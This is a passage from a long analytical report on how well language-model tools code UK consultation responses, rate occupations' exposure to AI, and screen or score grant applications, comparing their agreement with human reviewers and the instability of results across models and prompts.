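For ten questions, the Department for Transport also measured how well people agreed with each other. On nine of them, kappa was higher between CAT and people than among people. The results differ when grouped by who did the coding.

| Coders | Questions | Kappa between people | Kappa between CAT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained crowd workers, blind | 8 | 0.34–0.54 | 0.37–0.56 |
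| Researchers, correcting CAT's answers | 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Researchers, blind | 1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The results on the eight questions with crowd workers are good evidence that CAT can replace one such worker. CAT also agreed with the majority vote of three workers about as well as a typical worker did, even though each worker's own vote counted towards that majority. But the workers often disagreed, so matching them is a modest achievement.

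Professional researchers coded only one question blind, and on that question they agreed with each other much more closely than CAT agreed with them, though the researchers' kappa comes from only 50 responses. They had also built the list of codes together and discussed new ones as they went, so they shared an understanding that CAT could get only from the written themes. But a policy team would have the same advantage, and for many consultations a policy team is the realistic alternative to CAT.

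An early test of Consult had a similar result. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 responses, and a senior adviser decided the correct themes. DSIT reports that the advisers matched the senior adviser's themes on 70% to 73% of responses, and the model matched them on 62%. The two advisers agreed with each other on only 62%. The model therefore seemed to do as well as the advisers when measured against their agreement with each other, but it was 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than they were when measured against the senior adviser's themes. These figures count only exact matches, so getting some of a response's themes right counts as a miss.

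The main weakness of human disagreement as a benchmark is that a model can agree with people as closely as they agree with each other and still be less accurate, as in Baranski and colleagues' simulations. The benchmark is also easier to meet when the themes are vague. Reviewers of the campaign responses on disability benefits reached an F1 of only 0.48 with each other, so Consult's scores in the 0.40s were close to the human standard. When reviewers agree this little, it would be better to rewrite the themes before judging the tool.

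### Whether the rankings would change

Officials argue that small differences in mapping rarely matter, because policy teams care about which concerns are most common, not exact counts. The evaluations partly support this. In the benefits consultation, reviewers' corrections moved the average theme by half a place in the ranking, and no theme moved more than three places. The Incubator for AI left out themes with fewer than 5% of responses, which is reasonable because tiny changes can reorder them.

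In the Scottish consultation, Makinson and colleagues describe the rankings as nearly identical. The average move was also small, but in two of the six questions one theme moved five places. On another question the top two themes swapped:

| Theme | Consult's count | Count after review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

For each theme, most of these errors went in one direction. Reviewers removed theme A 84 times and added it 16 times, and they added theme B 70 times and removed it 18 times. Such one-sided errors do not average out, but clearer descriptions of the two themes might prevent many of them.

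These comparisons show how far reviewers moved the rankings away from Consult's own, so anchoring would make the rankings look more stable than they are. Only CAT's blind test compares a tool's rankings with independent human ones. The rank correlation was 0.86 overall but ranged from 0.51 to 0.98 across the 11 questions. The Department for Transport explains that two-thirds of the themes were about equally common on the question that scored 0.51. That is a fair explanation, but it means the order of those themes is unreliable.

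Published summaries often contain such near-ties. When the Independent Water Commission (2025) asked what people most wanted from the water system, 361 respondents answered "other" and explained their answer. The summary ranks climate resilience third with 11%, holistic water management fourth with 10% and regulation fifth with 9%. Each gap is about four responses, so labelling a few responses differently could reverse the order. The Department for Transport's internal guidance avoids this problem by recommending phrases like "a dominant view was" over exact percentages.

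CAT gives its users a margin of error for each theme, but the margin shows only how the share would vary with a different set of respondents, and it is calculated as if the tool's labels were correct. In a consultation with 25,600 responses, a theme with a 20% share would have a margin of about ±0.5 percentage points. If CAT overcounted that theme as much as Consult overcounted theme A in Scotland, the error would be about 4 points.

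How people edit the themes can also change their ranking. In Scotland, reviewers split a theme about all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each characteristic. If 12% of responses mention a broad theme and reviewers split it evenly into three, each new theme may have only 4% and rank much lower, even though the responses are the same.

None of these evaluations reports how the rankings change with a different model or a reworded prompt. The Department for Transport comes closest. Its team found that minor prompt changes affected the results, and it had to rewrite prompts when it changed models. It also found that a majority vote improved the match with human rankings in particular, which suggests that the models did not all rank the themes alike. But it gives no figures for these effects. For Consult, the published evidence on rankings covers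 only the effect of human corrections.

### The case for accepting imperfect agreement

Officials can fairly reply to critics who want more than this that human coding seldom meets the standard either. Departments often send consultations to outside contractors, and they sometimes analyse only a sample of very large ones. People also make clerical mistakes. In the early test of Consult, the two advisers skipped a response, misplaced a label or misapplied the method in about 2.5% of cases. Critics who reject Consult for its F1 of 0.76 should also consider what two teams of contractors would have scored.

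The tools also save a lot of time and money. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year across all its consultations. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT cuts the cost of a medium-sized consultation by 50% to 70%.

Officials also stress that people stay in control. Policy staff approve the themes, read responses to find quotations and write the report. The Independent Water Commission had experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups. The most common theme need not decide the policy, because consultations are not votes and respondents choose whether to take part. The *Insights* page reports strong support for Consult, and approval of the human oversight, among 144 members of the public who discussed it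 in 18 sessions.

This is a strong case for using the tools to organise responses and find those that staff should read. It is a weaker case for trusting the counts, because people cannot correct labels they never look at. At the Scottish reviewers' typical speed of 23 seconds per answer, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400 answers, a small share of those in the water consultation. The Department for Transport treats checking CAT's mapping as optional and recommends spending staff time on the themes instead.

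The benchmark also doesn't measure how errors add up across responses. In a large team, one coder may overuse a theme that another underuses, and some of these errors cancel in the total. A single model that misunderstands a theme can repeat the mistake across all 50,000 responses. A department that used the same model for every consultation could also repeat it from one policy to the next.

A blind random sample would address most of these problems. Reviewers would code a few hundred responses before seeing the tool's answers, and the department would use their codes to correct the totals, as Dell and Rambachan recommend. The department could also rerun the mapping with other models and publish the range of rankings. Four more runs would cost roughly £1,000 at the price of the water exercise. Manual analysis costs up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses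 to support policymaking*, the government's page on Consult. As of September 2026, Consult was not taking on new consultations and the government planned a wider roll-out in 2027, which leaves time to run these checks first.

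## Measures with no right answer to check: how exposed jobs are to AI

To find out whether the jobs that AI could do are disappearing, economists give each occupation an exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could speed up. The scores are often based on a language model's ratings. No document contains the right answer for an accountant, so these ratings can't be checked the way themes in consultation responses can, where a third person can read the response and decide whether the AI tool or the reviewer chose the right theme.

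The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and GPT-4 supplied one of the two sets of ratings. The Financial Times newsletter *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that the vast majority of headline-making studies on AI and jobs are based on these scores.

### From a list of tasks to a score

The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database that described 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks in the version used. For each task, a rater judges whether a language model would at least halve the time that an average worker needs, without lowering the quality. The rubric has four labels:

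- E0: the model would not save that much time, or the quality would fall.
- E1: a chatbot alone would save that much time.
- E2: a chatbot alone might not, but software built on the model could.
- E3: the model would save time if it could also handle images. The researchers count this as E2.

An occupation's score is a weighted share of its tasks, and tasks that the database marks as core usually count double. There are three versions:

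α = share of E1

β = share of E1 + 0.5 × share of E2

ζ = share of E1 + share of E2

The paper mainly uses β. Here is an invented entry for a housing officer, with labels from two models.

| Task | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to tenants | 2/7 | E1 | E1 |
| Summarise long case files | 2/7 | E2 | E1 |
| Inspect flats for damp | 2/7 | E0 | E0 |
| Negotiate repayment plans | 1/7 | E0 | E2 |
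| **α** | | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| **β** | | 0.43 | 0.64 |

If "highly exposed" means a β above 0.5, the housing officer is highly exposed by model B's ratings but not by model A's. Parts of the rubric support each model's ratings. The rubric describes a system that reads up to 2,000 words, which makes long case files E2. But raters are also supposed to consider OpenAI's "most powerful" model, and current models can read far more than 2,000 words. Repayment plans are E0 under the rule for tasks that need a lot of human interaction, but negotiating contracts is labeled E2 in one of the rubric's examples.

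Even with the same labels, the result depends heavily on how E2 tasks are counted. Based on the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% do if tasks that need future software count in full. The widely quoted figure of 19% comes from β.

GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on 81% of tasks about direct exposure (α). Because each labelled only about 15% of tasks as E1, much of that agreement could be chance, and kappa is only about 0.23. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for α, compared with 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ. A second version of the prompt lowered GPT-4's average occupation score from 0.33 to 0.26.

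Eloundou and colleagues say that neither set of ratings should be treated as the truth. The human raters knew language models well but were mostly unfamiliar with the occupations. Correcting the model's scores against a validation sample of human ratings would therefore only bring them closer to the raters' guesses.

### Three newer models with the same rubric

Yin and colleagues gave the same rubric and tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, the 3.6-fold gap mentioned earlier, and pairs of models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels. According to the Financial Times, Gemini gave the lowest scores and Claude the highest. Economists were 10% exposed in GPT-4's original ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's.

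Press reports and commentary describe these figures in conflicting ways. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a news page from Yin's university, Northwestern, describes 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. It gives a separate range, 3% to 51%, for the share of occupations at high risk. But *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin for IZA World of Labor, calls 14% to 51% the share of occupations with "high direct exposure", and the newsletter also describes it as a share of jobs. The university's description fits the paper, whose abstract reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure, the ratio of 51 to 14. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which uses a different exposure index, also cites 0.14 and 0.51 as means.

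The models agree so little partly because their averages differ. If one model labels 14% of tasks as directly exposed and another labels 51%, they must disagree on at least 37% of tasks, so they can agree on at most 63%. The gap in averages would matter less if the models ranked the jobs alike, but Yin says their rankings "barely correlate". The phrase "direct exposure" suggests these figures are for α, the version on which GPT-4 and the human raters agreed least in 2023. The results for β might be more stable.

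Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate how employment had changed in more exposed jobs compared with less exposed ones. The estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold across models. The estimates for counties ranged from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one. Yin's opinion piece describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains. That is too strong, because an insignificant positive estimate is also compatible with no effect or a small loss. Still, as with some of the earnings-call measures, whether researchers find a significant effect depends on which model they use.

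### Errors that depend on the kind of job

Classical error, which is random noise unrelated to the true value or to anything else that affects the outcome, only makes an effect look smaller than it is. Researchers often assume that any poor measure does the same, but the models' disagreements are not random in this way. According to the newsletter, Claude gave high exposure scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. At least one model's error is therefore concentrated in management jobs.

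Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, work out what non-classical error does to an estimate. Their paper is about scores based on records of chatbot use, but the algebra also applies to models' ratings. Let the score be λ times the true exposure plus noise, where λ is above 1 if the score exaggerates the differences between jobs and below 1 if it understates them. Then:

estimated effect = true effect × λV(E) ÷ (λ²V(E) + V(noise))

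V(E) is the variance of true exposure. If it is 16 times the variance of the noise, the results are as follows.

| λ | Estimated effect ÷ true effect |
|---|---|
| 1 (classical error) | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 |

A score that understates the differences between jobs therefore exaggerates the effect of each point of exposure. Researchers can remove this problem by standardising the scores and measuring the effect of a typical difference in exposure between jobs, instead of the effect of a fixed number of points.

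Standardising does not help if the jobs a model scores wrongly are changing for other reasons. In this invented example, both models give writers and builders the same scores, but only model B scores managers as exposed.

| Group | Change in employment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | +2% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Managers | −4% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Builders | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A straight-line fit suggests that employment rises by 0.8 percentage points for every extra 0.1 of exposure when model A scores the jobs, but falls by about 0.4 points when model B does. If managers lost their jobs because companies removed a layer of management for reasons unrelated to AI, model B's negative result is not evidence of AI's effect on employment.

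### Rankings and levels in British jobs

The strongest evidence in favour of the scores is that models often rank jobs alike even when they disagree about how exposed jobs are overall. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer of GLM rate 44 work tasks in 25 groups of British occupations. They weighted the ratings by how important workers said each task was in their own job. Their rubric required a time saving of only 25% and asked for the probability of each label instead of a single choice.

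The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Average exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. A modest difference in averages can produce a large difference in shares when many jobs score close to the cut-off. With a single model, raising the required time saving to 50% also cut the share above 0.5 sharply, from 29% to 4%, although the ranking hardly changed.

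They also measured how reliably one rating reproduces the ranking of tasks when something about the rating process changes.

| What changed | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| The run (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
| The run (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| The wording of the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.85 |
| The model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
| The model version, within Google | 0.75 |
| The company | 0.76 |

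Switching from one Google model to another changed the ranking as much as switching to another company's model, so a researcher who tests one model from each company could still underestimate the variation.

Other recent studies also found stable rankings. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to score occupations for an analysis of Chinese job advertisements, and reports a reliability of 0.81 for a single model's exposure scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used three models to rate how feasible it would be to train AI to do each task by trial and error, and their scores correlated at about 0.97. The models' average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

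These results suggest that the instability Yin and colleagues found has a lot to do with the 2023 rubric. When Henseke and colleagues used that rubric with one of their own models, the ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's ratings under the new rubric, which was lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The ratings from the old rubric were also slightly worse at predicting which workers said they used AI. Future studies may get more stable ratings by using the new rubric, but many existing ones rely on ratings made with the old one.

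Models can rank occupations similarly and still lead to different findings. In the British data, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2% after 2022 relative to less exposed ones, and the estimate varied little between models (1.8% to 2.2%). New job advertisements also fell in more exposed occupations under all nine models. But when the researchers allowed for how many people in each occupation work from home, seven models gave a significant positive result and two gave a small negative one.

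The reason is that exposure and home working have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations. Once the analysis removes what they have in common, little is left except the part of the scores on which the models disagree. The pay result depends less on the choice of model, but it isn't evidence that AI lowered pay, since the gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT. Henseke and colleagues say that neither result identifies an effect of AI.

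### What the scores claim to measure

Defenders can fairly say that critics often blame exposure scores for failing at something the scores were never meant to do. Eloundou and colleagues set out to measure technical feasibility. They did not forecast when employers would adopt AI, and their scores do not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that people citing the scores have not always mentioned these limits. The word "exposed" probably contributes to this, because it suggests danger. A worker who could use AI to finish half of their tasks twice as fast might lose their job, earn more or get more work.

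A rise in the scores is poor evidence that more work has become feasible for AI, although newer models may give higher scores because AI has improved. GPT-5 rated jobs as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 had, and the Financial Times reports that Yin attributes some of the increase to newer models having information about AI's recent abilities. This is plausible for GPT-5 and Claude, but it can't explain why Gemini 2.5, also a 2025 model, gave such low scores. In the British study, average exposure fell across three generations of Google models, from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29, while OpenAI's models went from 0.35 up to 0.46 and back to 0.35.

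A rubric that listed a specific system's abilities would at least make ratings from different years comparable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel (2026) goes further and proposes basing the ratings on external evidence of what AI systems can do, with regular updates.

Yin and colleagues also object that having AI rate jobs' exposure to AI is circular. The British scores partly address this, since they correlate about equally well with the human ratings from 2023 (0.758) and with GPT-4's (0.753). If the models shared a bias that people lacked, the correlation with GPT-4's ratings should have been higher. But the two sets of ratings are not fully independent, because OpenAI's researchers had adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to human labels.

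### Whether the scores mostly measure cognitive work

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, argues that the scores largely measure how much thinking a job requires. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's exposure scores correlated at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and −0.83 with an index of manual ability. For AIOE, an older index that links AI applications to the abilities each job needs, the correlations were 0.85 and −0.91. More exposed jobs paid more on both measures, but they paid less when Rai compared jobs with similar cognitive content.

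The correlations alone are not a strong objection. Language models work with text, so any accurate measure of what they can do should give lawyers a higher score than roofers. With a correlation of 0.70, the cognitive index also accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores. Rai found that a measure based on the text of patents was almost unrelated to cognitive content (0.13), but it was also unrelated to the other two exposure measures, so it may measure something else. Rai acknowledges that nobody has tested its validity in this comparison.

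The argument is much stronger for studies of employment. Cognitive jobs differ from manual ones in many ways besides exposure to AI, including how easily people can do them from home. If demand for office workers falls for a reason other than AI, a score that mainly separates office work from manual work will make the fall look like an effect of AI. All nine models can share this problem, so averaging their scores won't solve it.

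The British survey offers some evidence that the scores contain more than this. Even within broad classes of occupation, workers with more exposed jobs were more likely to report using AI. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised the probability by 23 percentage points, or 15 after allowing for workers' use of other workplace technology. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, predicted AI use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and did not rise in the least exposed fifth.

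This supports using the scores to predict where people will adopt AI. However, workers may have absorbed the same public discussion as the models about which jobs AI can do, which could make workers in those jobs quicker to call their software "AI". Henseke and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out.

### How the scores reach public policy

Northwestern University says governments and international organisations use AI-generated exposure scores to identify vulnerable sectors and plan job training. A ministry could use a stable ranking to choose whom to retrain first, but it could not set the budget without knowing whether 3% or 51% of occupations are at high risk.

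The best-documented check by a public body comes from Skills England, a UK government agency that relied heavily on language models to build a related product, the Standard Skills Classification, released in 2026. According to Henseke and colleagues, repeated runs of the same prompts gave significantly different scores, and the agency revised its scoring procedure. The revision addresses variation between runs, but in the British job ratings, changing the model affected scores more than repeating the run did.

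*Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) already used three models and averaged eight runs of each. Yet some researchers still rely on the original ratings. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November study of working conditions, takes GPT-4's 2023 scores as its main measure of exposure to language models and does not use the human ratings. It repeats its main comparisons using AIOE, which is a useful check, although AIOE is also closely linked to cognitive work.

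A review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at the International Labour Organization, compared exposure measures from several studies and found that they converge on high-wage jobs. Policymakers can probably rely on that broad pattern. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, an article from the US think tank Equitable Growth, stresses the need to know who or what produced a score and under which assumptions. In the opinion piece, Yin goes further, advising against basing any training or education plan on one model's estimate. That advice seems right for plans that depend on a total or on the position of a single occupation, such as accountants, whom Claude rated as highly exposed and Gemini did not.

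### What outcome data could settle

Exposure as the 2023 rubric defines it can be observed, though with difficulty. Researchers could draw tasks at random from the US database and have people who do those jobs complete them with and without an AI system. Others would judge the quality of the work without knowing whether AI was used. With 100 tasks, the share on which AI halves the time would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 14% from 51%. Researchers could then use the results as a validation sample to correct the models' scores. The main difficulties are cost and tasks that take weeks or depend on other people.

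Records of AI use are cheaper, but they measure adoption, and the users are not typical workers. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. When they replaced the consumer records with business records from the same company, the estimated effect on employment changed sign. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were allocated using a ranking based on such records, 39% of the money would go to occupations that were not among the most exposed after Yin and Ogut adjusted for the make-up of the workforce.

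The newsletter notes that GPT-4's ratings match actual use better than the newer models' ratings do. This is weak evidence that GPT-4's feasibility ratings are accurate, because people may not yet use AI for everything it can do. Repeating the comparison every year would show whether use moves towards the newer models' ratings.

Payroll data can show whether exposed workers lose their jobs, which is the question that matters most to policymakers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Henseke and colleagues list an earlier version of this study among those that use GPT-4's ratings, and cite other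 work that attributes the fall in early-career hiring to remote work instead.

Researchers could test both concerns by repeating the payroll analysis with several models' scores and comparing occupations that are equally cognitive and equally suited to remote work. A better test would compare the same occupation in firms that adopted AI early and firms that did not, because it would depend much less on any exposure score. If young workers' jobs disappeared mainly in the early adopters, AI would be a more likely cause than remote work. Even then, researchers could not tell from the payroll data which model had rated the tasks correctly, because AI can speed up a job without reducing the number of people who do it.

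## Screening and scoring grants

Errors that cancel out in an average over hundreds of occupations can still cause a single grant application to be rejected. Even so, funders have begun to use models to sort applications and existing grants, and at least one government team did so with no published test of the method.

### A yes-or-no question about DEI

In 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research, archives and museum projects, terminated most of its grants. To help choose them, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants. They asked it "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. The prompt did not define DEI.

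ChatGPT reportedly answered yes for 1,057 of 1,163 grants, or 91%. The 97% figure that also appears in reports is the share of grants the agency terminated. If both figures refer to the same grants, the agency terminated at least 6% of them without a yes from ChatGPT.

With the words "at all", even a slight connection counts. A history of women's colleges relates to inclusion on almost any reading, whether or not the project promotes a policy. A question that gets the same answer for nine grants in ten also does little to distinguish between them.

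NEH staff had also rated the grants, and their ratings could serve as a comparison. But the high share of yes answers would limit agreement, however good the individual answers were. If staff had linked half of the grants to DEI, for example, the two sets of labels could match on at most 59% of grants (50% yes in both and 9% no in both).

Nobody seems to have published a re-run of the exercise with other models or a written definition, so the effect of the prompt on the 91% is unknown. It could be large, since a narrow definition of "pro environment" greatly lowered the ratings in Asirvatham and colleagues' test. Researchers could easily run a similar test on the spreadsheets released from the NEH case, comparing a broad definition, such as any mention of a minority group, with a narrow one, such as a stated aim of changing who gets jobs or funding.

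In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled that the grant terminations were unlawful. She treated the classification as the government's own, so officials could not avoid responsibility by attributing it to ChatGPT. She based her decision on the government's powers and the grant holders' constitutional rights. She set no standard of accuracy for such labels and did not decide whether another prompt would have measured DEI better. A more accurate classification would probably not have made the terminations lawful, because the court objected to ending grants for their viewpoint.

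### Scoring 2,267 UK applications

The best test of whether models can judge grant applications comes from the UK. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees most government research funding, opened up data on past applications to find out whether AI could reduce reviewers' workload (Chemistry World, *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*). *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 of these applications, from two social science calls and two engineering and physical science calls in 2023.

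The applications were confidential, so the team could use only open models that ran inside a secure system with no internet connection. It chose six: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The models scored each application from 1 to 6. For the Gemma models, the team made ten prompts by combining five wordings of the request with a long and a short version of the assessment criteria. It then averaged the ten scores to get a steadier ranking. The largest Gemma model did best.

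| Who is compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Gemma and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two single reviewers | 0.24 |
| Gemma and the panellists' average | 0.17 |
| Gemma and a single panellist | 0.14 |
| Two single panellists | 0.38 |

The reviewers are academics who assess individual applications. The panellists then score the applications that pass this stage, before meeting to rank them.

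Gemma's 0.26 can't be compared directly with the reviewers' 0.24, because Gemma was compared with an average of several reviewers, which is easier to match than one person, as with the politeness ratings. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, one of them should correlate with the average of three others at about 0.34 (0.24 × √3 ÷ √(1 + 2 × 0.24)). Gemma is therefore somewhat worse than a single reviewer on either comparison.

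The gap between Gemma and the panellists is wider, but part of it comes from how UKRI runs its panels. Panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which makes them more likely to agree with each other. They also score only the stronger applications, and applications of similar quality are harder to rank by any method. In one of the social science calls, Gemma's correlations with two of the three sets of panellists' scores were close to zero (0.003 and 0.020).

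Gemma and the other models also received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, although the prompts asked about the team, the budget and ethics. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative. All six models are far behind the best current ones, which might do better, though how much better is unknown. Disagreement among reviewers limits how well any model could score on this test.

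### Why a fixed cut-off is unsafe

The models' scores clustered near the top of the scale. On average they were higher than the reviewers' scores and, with few exceptions, much less spread out. If a funder rejected every application scoring below 4.5, the number of rejections would therefore depend mostly on the model and prompt. The following estimates are for one social science call with 282 applications, in which the reviewers' mean score was 4.27. The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

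| Model and prompt | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share below 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, short criteria | 4.41 | 0.47 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B, long criteria | 4.82 | 0.29 | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B, long criteria | 5.00 | 0.27 | 3% |
| Qwen 3 32B, long criteria | 5.09 | 0.38 | 6% |

Replacing the short criteria with the long ones would cut rejections from about 162 to 38, with the same model and applications. For this reason, Thelwall and colleagues use only rank correlations, and they suggest that funders could rescale the scores to match the range of human scores.

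If a funder rejects a fixed share of applications, such as the lowest fifth, the model's overall scoring level no longer affects how many are rejected, but closely bunched scores remain a problem. In one of the engineering calls, Gemma's average scores across ten prompts had a standard deviation of 0.29 between applications. A single run that gave an application 4 instead of 5 would lower its average by 0.1. Near the boundary of the lowest fifth, that would move it down past roughly a tenth of the 524 applications.

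### What a correlation of 0.26 means for applicants

Funders most often consider models for triage, in which a quick first check removes weak applications before the full review. Suppose a funder rejects the fifth of applications with the lowest model scores, and the scores have a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the ordinary correlation r is slightly higher:

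r = 2 × sin(π × 0.26 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.27

Let x be how many standard deviations an application's model score is above the mean. The chance that the reviewers would place the application above their median is then

Φ( r × x ÷ √(1 − r²) )

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The lowest fifth have an average x of about −1.4, for which the formula gives 35%. Averaging over the whole fifth gives almost the same answer. Of 1,000 applications, the funder would reject 200, and the reviewers would have put about 70 of those in their upper half.

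The same method shows what happens if the funder rejects more applications, uses one human reviewer (with a correlation of 0.34), or uses a lottery.

| Method | Reject a fifth: share of rejects above the median | Reject a fifth: share of reviewers' top fifth lost | Reject half: share of rejects above the median | Reject half: share of reviewers' top fifth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
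| Gemma, ten prompts | 35% | 10% | 41% | 35% |
| One reviewer | 30% | 8% | 38% | 30% |

Whether 35% is alarming depends on how many applications the funder can support. An application just above the median has little chance in a call that funds one in five, so wrongly rejecting it seldom changes who gets the money. The loss from the top fifth matters more. At 10%, the reviewers never see about 20 of the 200 applications they would have funded. If the model rejects half of all applications, that number rises to about 70.

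Some of these losses would have happened anyway, because reviewers often disagree with each other. With a correlation of 0.24 between individual reviewers, the average scores of two separate groups of three would correlate at only about 0.49. Gemma's results are also close to those of one reviewer, which is a reason to give a model's score about as much weight as one reviewer's opinion. But few funders would let a single reviewer reject an application that nobody else had read.

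Thelwall and colleagues give another measure of the same weakness. Given two applications, Gemma would give the higher score to the one reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Older applications and a biased standard

A smaller Swedish test gave similar results. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) used 142 medical research fellowship applications from 1994, available under Sweden's freedom of information law. They scanned the printed forms, removed personal details, translated the Swedish text into English and ran each application five times through several open models.

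The models' scores had a mean correlation of 0.22 with the experts' average. The highest was 0.33, from the same Gemma model when it received only the title and summary. When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but this happened for only 26 applications, so the true figure could be between about 0.3 and 0.8. Each panel's score also probably reflected several people's views, which makes it a harder standard than a single reviewer's score.

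Adding the full text did not clearly improve the scores. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were making "pattern-based guesses rather than 'evaluations' in any meaningful sense". That seems fair, because assessing the methods carefully would require the pages that describe them. The models could instead have been responding to topics or styles that reviewers tend to like.

In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that the women among these applicants had to be substantially more productive than the men to get comparable scores. A model that reproduced the 1994 scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias too. Higher agreement with past reviewers is therefore not always an improvement, and a funder should also check whether a model's scores differ between groups of applicants with similar records. The UK study's project page, the University of Sheffield's *Can Large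 Language Models support research grant peer review?*, lists the effects on equality among the questions the team set out to investigate.

### Applications damaged on purpose

Researchers can test a model without relying on reviewers' scores by making an application worse in a known way and checking whether the model's review criticises the change. Thorne, James and colleagues did this in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), using six real engineering and physical science applications and 42 kinds of damage. For example, they inflated budgets, removed key staff, shortened timetables and deleted the explanations of abbreviations. An open model, GPT-OSS-20B, then reviewed each version, and three other models judged whether the review had criticised the damage.

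The reviews picked up only 21.2% of the faults. Results depended on how the researchers organised the review.

| Method | Average detection score (0 to 1) | Reliability of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Whole application at once | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Five invented reviewers and a chair | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Section by section | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Reliability here means only consistency across repeated runs. If one run has a reliability of 0.14, a funder would have to average about 25 runs to reach 0.8, compared with 4 for the section-by-section method. The six applications may have been similar in quality, which would make all three reliability figures lower than in an ordinary funding call.

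The five invented reviewers, who included a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, all ran on the same model. Giving it several roles made the review more expensive but no more accurate or stable. This fits the earlier evidence that averaging does not remove errors the scores share. Reviewing section by section also lowered the scores by about 1.2 points on the six-point scale, which is another reason to distrust a fixed cut-off.

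Mismatches between the application and the funding call were the easiest faults to detect (0.41). The researchers had created these by altering the call, not the application, and suspect that the model had learned what such calls usually look like. Clarity problems went almost undetected (0.06), and no review flagged unexplained abbreviations. The model could probably interpret them, but a human panel from several fields might not be able to.

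The low detection rate doesn't show that the model is worse than human reviewers, because nobody gave them the damaged versions. A busy expert might also fail to mention a missing abbreviation when listing an application's main faults. The study does offer some evidence about which faults this model overlooks, but it tested one fairly small model on six applications from one university. Thorne and colleagues describe it as exploratory, and think that, under human supervision, models may be useful for giving structured feedback and checking whether an application fits the call.

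### Screening for fit in India

Whether an application fits the call is also the easiest thing to ask a model as a yes-or-no question, but a test in India went badly. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a keyword list on 959 applications to a national programme, 323 of which a committee had passed on to expert review.

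| Method | Rejected by the method | Of those, passed by the committee | Share of the committee's choices lost |
|---|---|---|---|
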